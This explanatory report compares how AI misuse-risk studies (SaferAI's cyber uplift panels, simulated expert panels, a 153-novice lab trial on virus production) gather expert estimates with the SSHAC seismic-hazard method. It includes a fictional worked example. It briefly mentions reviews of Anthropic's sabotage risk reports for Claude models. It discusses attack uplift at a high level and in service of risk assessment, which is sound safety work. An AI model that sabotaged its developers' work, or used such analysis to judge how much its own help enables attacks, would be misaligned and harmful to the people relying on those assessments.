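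Advocates may be more willing to change their minds about narrower questions. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had collaborated with their scientific opponents. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave more complicated answers. One respondent said the joint studies had shown when each side's intuition held. These are participants' own accounts, but an integrator can use this kind of knowledge. If a machine learning expert and a biologist learned that AI advice helped novices plan an experiment but not recover from mistakes, the integrator could estimate those two effects separately, even if the experts still disagreed about the overall risk.

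## How AI risk studies now obtain estimates that cross disciplines

Some AI risk studies ask experts narrow questions, such as how likely a criminal group is to complete one step of a cyberattack with an AI model's help. SaferAI, an organization that researches AI risk management, ran a pilot on a single step in early 2025 and published a general method and nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks later that year. SaferAI looks for people who know both AI and the field of the attack, and asks them directly for estimates. A SSHAC study would instead build a team whose members learn from specialists in each field.

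### Test tasks as an interface quantity

The general method, set out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), simplifies the joint node by telling experts what to assume about the AI. It starts with a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks for AI models, and ranks the tasks by difficulty. Experts then estimate how likely an attacker would be to complete a step with an AI model if a given task were the hardest the model could solve. They assume that the model solves that task more than nine times out of ten and usually fails at anything harder. They also have to infer what else such a model could do.

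In SSHAC terms, the hardest task a model can solve is an interface quantity. AI testers determine which tasks a model can solve, and cyber experts estimate what that means for an attack. When a new model appears, analysts can test it and look up the corresponding risk without consulting the experts again. The experts answer on the assumption that the attacker has full access to the model's abilities, so nobody has to estimate how often the model would refuse to help.

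This method works only if experts can estimate risk well enough from the hardest task an AI model solves. Two models might solve the same tasks but differ in how well they guide an unskilled user, and the method would assign both the same risk estimate.

### The pilot

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried this on one step of an attack on a large company, in which a criminal group creates and deploys malware. They chose five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve them. Professional forecasters in another study had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%.

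The organizers invited 20 people with expertise in both cybersecurity and AI. Eleven accepted, nine attended, and seven stayed for the whole two-hour online workshop. The organizers later excluded two people who had misunderstood the question, which left only five estimates for each of the harder tasks.

The workshop followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), in which participants give private estimates before and after a discussion. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and test arguments. In the pilot, each task took 15 minutes, including five for discussion.

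The experts estimated that the AI models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. For a model that could solve the hardest tasks, the estimate was 40% to 65%. Much of this spread came from a disagreement between two groups, which the organizers had formed to keep discussions small. Group A thought many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that solved hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought the puzzles were too tidy to reveal much about real malware development, and that few criminals know how to use AI models effectively. Because the groups met separately, neither had to answer the other's argument.

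Murray and colleagues published the individual estimates. On the fourth task, the three remaining members of Group A settled on 55%, 60% and 60%, and the two in Group B both chose 33%. The average is 48%, about seven points from the nearest estimate. Averaging gives Group A's argument a weight of 0.6 only because three of the five remaining experts were in that group. A TI team might choose the same weight, but it would have to explain why.

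The estimates also show how quickly discussion can produce agreement. On the first task, the four members of Group A gave initial estimates between 27% and 35%. After five minutes, all four were at 28% or 29%, though nobody can tell whether the second estimates were more accurate.

Some experts needed more information about the AI side. One estimated a 60% chance of success for a task that seemed very impressive, while admitting to not understanding "exactly what's going on at every stage." The organizers had used an AI model to help write task summaries for the experts, and a creator of Cybench had reviewed the summaries. A resource expert in the room could have explained the task and answered questions.

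Participants also wanted to know how well defended the company was, how long the attackers had, and whether the AI model could solve each task consistently or only once. Murray and colleagues noticed that experts were making different assumptions. The later method's nine-in-ten rule settled the question of consistency. But a better definition would not have settled the dispute between the groups, because they disagreed about what the evidence meant. Murray and colleagues recommend measuring uplift more directly, by comparing people who have an AI model's help with people who don't.

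### Fifty estimates for one ransomware model

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to nine complete attack scenarios, from simple phishing to state espionage. Each model combines the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt gets through every step, and the damage per successful attack. SaferAI used a human panel for only one of the nine, a model of ransomware attacks on small businesses.

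The workload explains why. The ransomware model has ten factors, each estimated at five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to make 50 estimates. Each estimate required four numbers: the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between the two limits. Each expert therefore had to give 200 numbers in each of the two rounds, along with written reasons. SaferAI had already reduced the work by leaving out steps that attackers complete at least 85% of the time without AI.

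SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked in their own time and met online between rounds for a discussion led by superforecasters. SaferAI's general method also gives experts past attack rates, incident reports, advice on forecasting and simple calibration exercises. A single model can take a month of part-time work.

To combine the answers, the analysts first turn each one into a probability distribution. If an expert's best guess is 40%, with 70% confidence that the true value is between 25% and 60%, they fit a curve that peaks near 40% and has about 70% of its area between those limits. A computer then picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and calculates the damage. It repeats this many times. The experts are not weighted by performance, so each is equally likely to be picked.

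Using one expert's estimates at a time keeps that person's view of the attack intact. Suppose one expert thinks AI will double both the number of attempts and the chance of success, while another thinks it will change neither. Damage would quadruple under the first view and stay the same under the second, so the average is 2.5 times the original. If the computer chose an expert separately for each factor, the average would be 2.25 times, and half the results would combine one expert's assumption about attempts with the other's assumption about success.

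This resembles the equal weighting of logic trees in a Level 4 SSHAC study, except that SaferAI's experts all filled in the same model. They could disagree about its numbers but could not add a branch for a different kind of attack.

The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. For the quantities, their disagreement increased with the AI model's assumed ability. One expert gave an estimate only a third of the baseline without AI, apparently ignoring the baseline. Another gave the same answer at all five levels of ability. These answers could be mistakes or considered opinions, and a TFI would have asked the experts which they were before combining them with the rest.

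Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were far from the group average, as they might if they took their colleagues' disagreement seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts. It doesn't measure whether the experts are right, and Murray and colleagues note that the whole group could be far from the truth.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the models suggested that the best AI systems of October 2025 increased the risk. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, but they hope that publishing specific numbers will help experts see where they disagree.

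Another group has already reused some of the step-by-step probabilities from the ransomware model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses them to illustrate a different attack, in which the intruder takes over a corporate network. Different steps matter most in that attack, so the paper calls the resulting figure a placeholder and leaves it out of its headline estimate. A less careful reader could easily use a published number outside the scenario for which the experts gave it.

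### Panels for biological risks

Anterola and colleagues also tried to apply SaferAI's method to biological misuse, and concluded that the evidence was too sparse to set a numerical threshold. Cyber experts can draw on breach reports and databases of known software flaws. But sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that experts have to estimate how well hypothetical attackers would do without AI and how much better they would do with it, and they can't check either estimate against a record of real attacks.

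According to Anterola and colleagues, a panel needs several kinds of expert. Biological weapons experts would judge whether a scenario is realistic, and biodefense practitioners how well the barriers at each stage are likely to hold. Biosecurity experts would estimate real-world uplift from benchmark scores.

The list doesn't mention machine learning experts and leaves the joint node to biosecurity experts, who may not know how far to trust the scores. The pilot had a similar problem even though its organizers recruited people who knew both fields.

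Anterola and colleagues found no published biological study with all four features they wanted: a method accepted by several companies, coverage of the whole process, separate estimates for each stage, and an explicit baseline without AI. For example, a 2024 experiment by the research organization RAND compared attack plans made with and without AI and found no significant difference, but it scored whole plans and did not estimate each stage. Anthropic's trials cover more of the process, but outsiders can't replicate them. A consortium led by the research organization FAR.AI is working on the problem, with SaferAI in charge of the risk modeling.

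Nobody can test such estimates against past attacks, so readers have to rely heavily on the experts' reasoning. That makes it more important to record the experts' arguments and have someone weigh them, which averaging the estimates doesn't do.

### The shortage of experts

The people SaferAI looks for are scarce, as participants noted at Jackson and colleagues' workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modeling and AI governance. Jackson and colleagues, who reported on the workshop in September 2026, expect practical knowledge of AI to become more common over time.

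Workshop participants discussed two possible substitutes. Generalist forecasters sometimes do as well as specialists, but nobody knows whether they can judge how much a particular AI ability would help with a particular step of an attack. AI models that play the part of experts would be cheap and plentiful, but some participants doubted their validity. These models would also be estimating risks from systems like themselves.

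Participants also recognized that specialized knowledge and an understanding of how AI changes an attack often belong to different people, which affects how to assemble a team. SSHAC starts from a similar observation, but the workshop mainly discussed roles for organizations. Some participants wanted AI developers to build the first risk models and outside evaluators to challenge or extend them. They also thought that no organization should provide services to a developer and later audit it. These rules would help keep the checking independent, but they don't determine who should weigh a biologist's argument against a machine learning expert's.

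Participants broadly favored using several risk models built on different assumptions. A decision-maker can use models that give different estimates of annual damage if the same defense reduces that damage most in each. A SSHAC team would instead weight those assumptions in one logic tree. Keeping the models separate relies less on one team's judgment, but anyone who needs a single number still has to choose the weights.

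The account records opinions and does not test any of the proposals. It is also not independent of SaferAI, where four of its eleven authors work.

### Simulated panels

SaferAI used simulated experts to produce estimates for all nine cyber risk models. It gave one AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, five professional profiles and asked for an estimate from each. On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. The human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated panel's, so Murray and colleagues warn that the simulated panels may underestimate the risk in the other models too.

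Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, repeated both SaferAI panels with other AI models. On the pilot's questions, a panel simulated with GPT-5.1 differed from Group A by an average of 5.0 percentage points, and one simulated with Claude Opus 4.1 differed by 12.8. The two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. Agreement between a simulated panel and one human group doesn't show that either is right. Fritz also co-authored SaferAI's cyber study.

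The simulated experts were much less varied than their profiles suggested. After they exchanged arguments, different profiles running on the same AI model differed by only 0.5 points, while the same profile running on different models differed by 4.4. More profiles therefore add few independent opinions, and the narrow spread of answers understates the uncertainty.

Simulated panels are most useful for testing the questions. Lorenz and Fritz found that most of their simulated experts had misread one about ransom payments. The briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The question was about the amount paid by victims who pay, but most of the simulated experts started from $165,000, the average over all victims. Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question and ran the panel again, which brought the GPT-5.1 estimates within 6% of the human median. Organizers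 could run a similar check before questioning a human panel.

### SSHAC functions in the AI studies

None of these studies set out to follow SSHAC, but each carried out some of the same functions:

| Study | Impartial data briefing | Open advocacy | Accountable integration | Continuous review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues, pilot | Partial: written summaries of the tasks | Merged: experts defended their own estimates | Missing: organizers averaged the estimates | Missing: comments on the design and the paper |
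| Murray and colleagues, general method | Partial: written evidence and training | Merged: superforecasters question the experts | Missing: experts get equal weight | Partial: experts check the scenarios and baseline |
| Murray and colleagues, ransomware panel | Partial: written evidence and baseline values | Merged: experts defended their own estimates | Missing: experts got equal weight | Partial: one expert checked the baseline |
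| Murray and colleagues, other eight models | Partial: written evidence for simulated experts | Missing: one round without discussion | Missing: simulated experts got equal weight | Partial: one expert checked each baseline, and one checked all the AI estimates |
| Lorenz and Fritz, simulated panels | Partial: written evidence that analysts can vary | Merged: simulated experts gave reasons for their own estimates | Missing: a formula combined the estimates | Missing: tests of the results afterward |

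Anterola and colleagues describe who should be on a biological panel, but they don't assign separate roles to advocates and evaluators. Jackson and colleagues call for independent review without proposing a team to integrate the evidence.

SaferAI staff also did several jobs that a SSHAC study would divide among different people. They chose the scenarios, built the models, prepared the evidence, recruited the experts and calculated the results. Outside experts helped refine the scenarios and suggested changes to the baseline values, and SaferAI usually accepted those changes. But no panel followed the whole process and asked, for instance, whether someone with a different view of benchmarks should have taken part.

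SaferAI tested one of its reviewers, a cybersecurity expert, by secretly changing three of the twelve probabilities the expert was checking and writing false justifications for them. The expert objected to all three. One reviewer's success is limited evidence, but it shows more about the quality of the checking than a signed letter of approval would. SSHAC studies could use the same technique to test whether a PPRP notices a badly justified weight.

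### The case for the simpler design

The AI studies are far cheaper and quicker than a high-level SSHAC study. The pilot's workshop lasted two hours, and the organizers paid $200 to each participant who could accept it. The ransomware panel took much longer, but still far less time than the three or four years of a typical Level 3 or 4 study.

A full SSHAC study would also need more experts than SaferAI could find. A TI team of six and a review panel of five would require eleven people, not counting resource and proponent experts. SaferAI approached 43 people and recruited nine. Using some of those nine as reviewers could leave too few people to make the estimates.

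The simpler design is also easier to repeat. In SaferAI's pilot, two groups answered the same questions from the same material in two hours, which came close to the test that the SSHAC committee had set for its own method. Their disagreement showed that the estimate depended on who took part. A single TI team might have agreed on one distribution, and readers would not have known that another team would have chosen a different one.

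Equal weighting also limits the power of any one person. No lead integrator can dismiss a view, and nobody has to trust the sponsor to appoint impartial evaluators. The organizers still have a lot of influence through their choice of experts and questions, but the pilot published each expert's first and second estimates, so readers can recalculate the result without any expert they distrust. Rae and Alexander also found that complicated ways of combining judgments work no better than simple ones, which supports equal weighting.

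These advantages matter most when experts understand the question in the same way and differ only in their numbers, and less when they disagree about what the evidence means, as the pilot's groups did. In that case, someone has to examine the arguments on both sides, look for evidence that could decide between them, and justify the weight given to each. An IDEA panel could identify the few nodes that need this work, and a study would need a TI team only for those.

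## A worked example: assigning the roles for one AI risk estimate

Suppose a government agency wants to know the probability that a novice will complete a laboratory task with an AI model's help. It sponsors a small study that uses the SSHAC roles. The studies the experts discuss below are real, but the agency, the team and their estimates are fictional.

### The question and the people

The task is harmless, so researchers can safely watch novices attempt it, but it calls for some of the same skills as dangerous work. The novice is an adult with no more than two weeks of hands-on laboratory experience. They have eight weeks, an equipped laboratory, the internet, and one named AI model with its usual safeguards. They succeed if an assessor who doesn't know whether they used AI accepts their final sample. The baseline is a similar novice's chance of success with the internet but no AI.

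This level of detail is unusual. Jackson and colleagues point out that "meaningful uplift", a phrase used to discuss thresholds for biological weapons, has no numerical definition that anyone could enforce consistently.

| Role | Who fills it | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Resource experts | A tester of AI models and a researcher who knows the novice trial | Present the evidence and its limits |
| First proponent | A machine learning researcher | Argues that test scores carry over to practice |
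| Second proponent | A laboratory instructor | Argues that hands-on work remains the bottleneck |
| TI team | Two machine learning experts, two biologists, a statistician and a specialist in how beginners learn | Weighs the evidence and owns the estimate |
| Review panel | Five people who together cover the same fields | Checks the process and the justifications |

### Evidence from tests of AI models

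The first resource expert describes how AI models perform on biology tests. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* asks AI agents to interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records leading up to 20 real laboratory decisions and asked them what to do next. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the grading criteria, which were based on what the laboratory actually decided. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed.

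An impartial presentation would include the limits of these results. Each agent attempted each LabBench task only once, and the 95% interval for GPT-6 Astra's score runs from 34% to 48%. An agent could also lose points for proposing a reasonable experiment that the laboratory didn't choose. More importantly for this node, neither test involves a novice, and a novice may not know which hint to give.

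Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on eight sets of biology tasks that people can do at a computer. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). AI models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best help the models could give.

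### The trial with 153 novices

The second resource expert presents evidence from a physical laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. The 77 people in one group could use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the 76 in the other could use only the internet. Before being assigned to a group, everyone took four hours of training in using AI models.

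The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together modeled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus that does not cause disease. The organizers gave participants goals but no instructions, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant items. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

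| Task | Success with internet only | Success with AI | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 0.33 |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 0.06 |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.75 |
| Producing the virus | 12% | 18% | 0.19 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 0.29 |
| Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.76 |

The P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this favorable to AI if AI had no effect. The last row shows the trial's main outcome, which only four people with AI and five without it achieved.

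Other measures were more favorable to AI. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded at that task, compared with 63% of those without (P = 0.025). Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis they had not planned, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could modestly lower the success rate or greatly raise it.

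The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the three core tasks. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The tasks were also easier than a complete project. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous process, and the DNA task was simpler than real work of that kind. Participants chose which tasks to attempt, but they had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce the virus. The results for individual tasks therefore partly reflect those choices and the time participants had left.

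The AI models date from mid-2025 and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate, since newer models, better tools and more practiced users could increase the benefit. The resource expert should also disclose that the funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

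### Two proponents answer questions

The first proponent argues that the AI models in the trial failed because their advice was poor, a problem that newer models are correcting. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reported on transcripts of participants' conversations with the models. It found that the models had often given incorrect advice, including about which materials and method to use, and that the accuracy of such advice had risen by 2026. On this view, novices with a current model should gain much more than the trial suggests, as they already do on computer-based tasks.

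The TI team would ask why participants who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and why novices in Zhang and colleagues' study often did worse than the AI models they were using. Both findings suggest that users miss some of the benefit the models could provide.

The second proponent argues that better written advice can't replace practice. Participants in both groups of the trial named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because videos show people what to do with their hands. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, September 2026) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

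This proponent also has to explain why more than half of the novices managed to grow cells without AI, far more than the organizers had expected, even though the task depends on manual skill and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. AI also seemed to help most on this task. The researchers in the report that Hall describes are trained scientists, whose needs differ from those of beginners.

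### One phrase with two meanings

Suppose the agency had skipped the mixed team and hired two separate groups. The machine learning experts estimate a 0.5 chance that a novice gets "strong help" from the AI model. The domain experts, who know laboratory work, put the novice's chance of success at 0.30 with strong help and 0.10 without it. An analyst combines the two estimates:

0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20

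The baseline with the internet alone is also 0.10, so the estimated uplift is 0.10.

But the machine learning experts meant that the model would correctly answer most of the novice's questions. The domain experts imagined a novice who gets the right advice at the moment they are stuck, in a form they can act on. Suppose that only a quarter of the novices who get strong help in the first sense also get it in the second, and that the rest do no better than the baseline. The success rate with the machine learning experts' kind of strong help is then

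0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.15

and the answer for the node becomes

0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.125

The uplift falls from 0.10 to 0.025, although neither group has changed its mind. If the scenario's expected damage without AI were $10 million a year, this node alone would raise it to $20 million under the first calculation and $12.5 million under the second.

Either definition would work if both groups used it. With the domain experts' definition, the chance of strong help is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, and the total is again 0.125 × 0.30 + 0.875 × 0.10 = 0.125. "Strong help" is an interface quantity, like the magnitude scale that two seismic teams have to share. Seismologists have formulas for converting between magnitude scales, but none exists for converting between the two groups' definitions of strong help.

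Murray and colleagues warn that when analysts break a risk into small parts, experts who estimate different parts may each imagine a different mechanism, and the combined result may not describe any coherent scenario.

The 0.5 is ambiguous in another way. It could mean that half of all novices will get strong help, or that there is an even chance that this AI model gives strong help to everyone. With the original estimates, a single novice has a 0.20 chance of success under either reading. But if ten novices try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89% under the first reading and 81% under the second. The second reading reflects a lack of knowledge about the AI model, so it needs separate branches in the logic tree.

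### How the mixed team sets its weights

In a mixed team, the biologists can ask what "strong help" means before anyone multiplies. Suppose the team adopts the machine learning experts' definition and takes the 0.5 to mean half of all novices. Its members still disagree about how often those novices would succeed. Some think 0.30 is right even under this definition, because a novice with mostly correct answers will work out how to use them. Others find 0.15 more realistic. Each view becomes a branch of the logic tree:

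| View | Success with strong help | Success overall | Uplift | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores carry over | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.4 |
| Hands-on work is the bottleneck | 0.15 | 0.125 | 0.025 | 0.6 |
| Weighted mean | 0.21 | 0.155 | 0.055 | |

The trial offers one way to check the weights. It measured the effect of access to AI, whether or not the help was strong, so its result is comparable to the overall figures, which are 2 times the baseline under the first view and 1.25 times under the second. Both fall inside the trial's interval. The first view's 0.30 is three times the baseline, above the trial's upper limit of 2.62, but that is not a reason to reject the view, because 0.30 applies only when the help is strong.

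The statistician could also treat the interval as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The trial's results would then be about 1.7 times as likely under the second view as under the first. If the team had started with equal weights, the new weights would be about 0.37 for the first view and 0.63 for the second.

One of the machine learning experts objects that the 0.5 describes a current AI model, while the trial used older ones that often gave wrong advice. If the older models gave strong help to only a quarter of novices, the two views would have predicted overall success rates of 1.5 and 1.125 times the baseline. The trial's result would then be about 1.2 times as likely under the first view as under the second, and the weights would be about 0.55 and 0.45. A team of only biologists might have missed this correction.

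The trial therefore can't settle the weights, so the team must also use other evidence. It gives the second view 0.6 because novices in both studies seemed to struggle to get the best out of AI models. The team also notes that experts can be too optimistic. In a study that accompanied the trial, specialists and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Both forecasts were far too high.

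Another team might reasonably choose equal weights, which would raise the mean only from 0.155 to 0.1625. The two definitions of "strong help" gave answers 0.075 apart, so finding that mismatch was much more important than fine-tuning the weights.

The agency sees both branches as well as the weighted mean, so it knows that the uplift could plausibly be 0.025 or 0.10. Researchers could decide between these values by running a new trial, grading the advice each novice received, and comparing the success rate of novices who got mostly correct answers with that of the rest.

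### What the team records and what reviewers ask

The team has to explain each number, including those that nobody disputed. The 0.10 baseline is reasonable if the task resembles the harder ones in the trial, where 7% to 18% of novices succeeded without AI. It would be far too low for a task like growing cells. The calculation also assumes that novices who don't get strong help from AI do as well as novices without AI, but bad advice could make them do worse. If the chance of success for novices without strong help were 0.08 instead of 0.10, the node's mean would fall to 0.145 and the uplift to 0.045.

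The record should also define "strong help" in enough detail for an outsider to apply the definition. Its list of rejected views might include the claim that novices with AI would almost always succeed, which nothing in the trial supports.

NRC lists questions that regulators have found useful when they review a finished hazard study. They ask, for example, whether the team allowed for differences between studies that supplied its data, whether independent information supports its models, and how it separated natural variability from lack of knowledge. In this example, the review panel could ask:

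- Did the machine learning experts base the 0.5 on questions that novices ask, or on test questions written by specialists?
- How did the team allow for the age of the trial's AI models and their missing safety filters?
- Did anyone argue that AI advice could make novices do worse?
- Does the 0.6 rest on evidence that the team has already used to choose the 0.15?

The last question is whether the team counted the same fact twice. If it lowered its estimate to 0.15 because novices use AI poorly, it needs to explain why that fact also justifies giving the estimate more weight. It could answer that it first worked out what would follow if novices use AI poorly, then judged how likely that is. The reviewers would then decide whether the written record supports that answer.

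### A cyber counterpart

A similar node for cyber risk could be the probability that an inexperienced attacker, with an AI model's help, completes a defined stage of an intrusion into a practice network before the defenders stop it. One resource expert would present results from tests in which AI agents attack simulated networks, and another would present records of how quickly security teams respond. One proponent would argue that success in simulations carries over to defended networks, and the other would argue that active defenders remain the main obstacle.

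"Completes the stage" could mean different things to the two groups. A machine learning expert might count any run in which the agent eventually succeeds, while a cyber expert would count only runs in which it succeeds before anyone responds. AI companies' published thresholds already have this kind of mismatch. Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyber risk depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional harm to expect. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

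Time could be a better interface quantity, because both groups can measure it. The machine learning experts would estimate how long the stage takes with AI help, and the cyber experts would estimate how long defenders take to respond. Suppose the stage takes two hours in half of attacks and eight hours in the other half, and defenders respond after four hours in half of cases and after twelve in the other half. If the two times are independent, the attacker finishes the stage before defenders respond 75% of the time.

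They may not be independent, though. Fast attacks might be noisy and always trigger the four-hour response, while slow, quiet ones always go unanswered for twelve hours. The attacker would then finish first every time. Each group's estimate would still be correct, but the combined answer would be wrong unless someone understood how the AI model's behavior affects the defenders.

### When two teams can share a node

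Two teams can divide a node if the domain team needs to know nothing about the AI model beyond the interface quantity. Let S be success, h the level of help and m the AI model. The condition is

P(S | h, m) = P(S | h)

and the answer for the whole node is then

P(S | m) = Σₕ P(h | m) × P(S | h)

The machine learning team supplies P(h | m), the chance that the model gives each level of help. The domain team supplies P(S | h), the chance of success with that level of help.

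The teams could test this condition before relying on it. The machine learning team would choose conversations between novices and two AI models that it considers equally helpful, and the domain experts would read them without knowing which model was which. If the experts expected novices to do better with one model, the definition of help would be missing something, such as whether the advice warns about a common mistake.

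A second test would check whether both teams apply the definition the same way. Each team would rate the same 40 conversations, one per novice. The machine learning experts might rate 20 of them as strong help, and the domain experts might agree on only 5 of those 20, or a quarter. The teams would discover this disagreement before it affected any estimate.

Some parts of a laboratory task would probably pass these tests. For example, when a step involves choosing materials from a list, a specialist can mark the written answer right or wrong. The machine learning team could estimate how often a model answers novices' questions correctly, and the domain team could estimate how often novices who receive a correct answer finish the step.

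Estimating how much AI helps a novice judge whether cells are healthy is much harder to split between teams. The model's advice depends on what the novice notices and how they describe or photograph it, and the result depends on what they do next. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. A team that knew only how well AI models interpret good photographs would overestimate the help those people received. A mixed team should be responsible for this kind of estimate from the start.

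Murray and colleagues advise against splitting a step when data exist on its overall outcome but not on the mechanisms behind it. If a large new trial measured how often novices succeed at this task with the current AI model, the team could leave the node whole and start from that success rate, without having to define strong help. It would still need both kinds of expertise to adjust the rate for the next model.

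Without such a trial, the choice depends on whether the two groups can agree on a definition and apply it consistently. If their ratings still differ after they discuss the conversations with each other, a mixed team has to be responsible for the whole node, because the rate for converting one group's ratings into the other's is itself a joint node.

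## Where AI risk differs from seismic hazard: speed, secrecy and independence

The fictional agency's estimate applied to one named AI model. A seismic hazard study also describes a single moment, but the fault beneath a nuclear plant will behave in much the same way ten years later, while AI models change faster. At the end of October 2025, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which examined Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed little risk of sabotage. By February 11, 2026, Anthropic had written another report, on Claude Opus 4.6, which METR (2026) also reviewed. A Level 3 hazard study usually takes three or four years, so developers could release several new generations of an AI model before a study of that length was finished.

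### Keeping an estimate current

Hazard studies also go out of date, but more slowly. The US Department of Energy requires its facilities to recheck their hazard assessments at least every ten years, and the NRC recommends checking an old study against a new Level 1 study. The team compares the two studies' evidence, inputs, technical arguments and mean hazard, and checks the new result against the plant's design and any risk target.

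A change in the technical arguments matters even if the mean hazard stays the same. An AI risk team, for example, might learn that a developer had trained its model on a benchmark's questions. The team's estimate might still be about right, but the team could no longer justify it with the benchmark score. The NRC has no explicit rule for how large a change must be to matter, so the team has to judge that and document its reasons.

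The comparison can lead to five outcomes. The last column suggests what each might mean for the laboratory estimate:

| Outcome | Meaning in a hazard study | Level required | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | Set the old study aside and build a new one | 3 or 4 | AI help changes the task so much that the old stages no longer apply |
| Revise | Change only the parts that new evidence affects | 2 or 3 | A new trial changes the estimate of how often novices succeed without AI |
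| Refine | Adapt a regional study to one site | 2 or 3 | The team applies a general study of novices to a new AI model |
| Correct | Fix a nontechnical error in the documentation | None | The same |
| No update | Keep using the old study | None beyond the Level 1 check | A new AI model gives the same kind of help about as often |

Refining an existing study looks the most useful for AI. When the NRC wrote its guidelines in 2018, only the three operating plants in the western United States had hazard studies of their own. The rest adapted a regional study to their sites instead of starting again. A general study of where novices fail could be adapted to each new AI model in the same way.

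In the laboratory example, half of novices got strong help, and the team's mean estimate of the chance of success was 0.155. Suppose a new AI model gives strong help to 70% of novices and nothing else changes. The chance of success rises to 0.24 if test scores carry over to practice (weight 0.4) and to 0.135 if hands-on work is the bottleneck (weight 0.6). The mean rises to 0.177, and the uplift rises from 0.055 to 0.077. The machine learning experts could supply the 70% figure by rating new conversations.

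That shortcut would fail if the new model could watch a novice through a camera and point out mistakes as they happened. The team chose its lower success rate because novices struggled to use written advice, so it would have to revise that rate too.

A Level 1 study could show that an AI estimate was out of date, but it would be a weak basis for a new one. Its team would have about two people, so a joint node would have one evaluator from each field, and neither would have a colleague who could challenge them on their own subject. Level 2 is the minimum for revising or refining a study, and its team would also hear from outside experts. In NRC's experience, these experts should be paid.

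NRC doesn't say how long the smaller studies take. As a rough comparison, METR's 2025 review took ten weeks from the first official draft to publication, although METR was checking an argument that Anthropic had already written. Even a much shorter delay can matter. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered events only up to July 15, a gap that would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. SaferAI's method of looking up risk from test results could supply a provisional figure sooner.

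Assessors can also save work by defining in advance which future models an assessment will cover. Anthropic did this in its 2025 report, and METR agreed that Opus 4.1 was similar enough to Opus 4 for the same conclusions to apply. METR relied partly on confidential details about how the two models differed, so an outsider could not have made that judgment from the public report.

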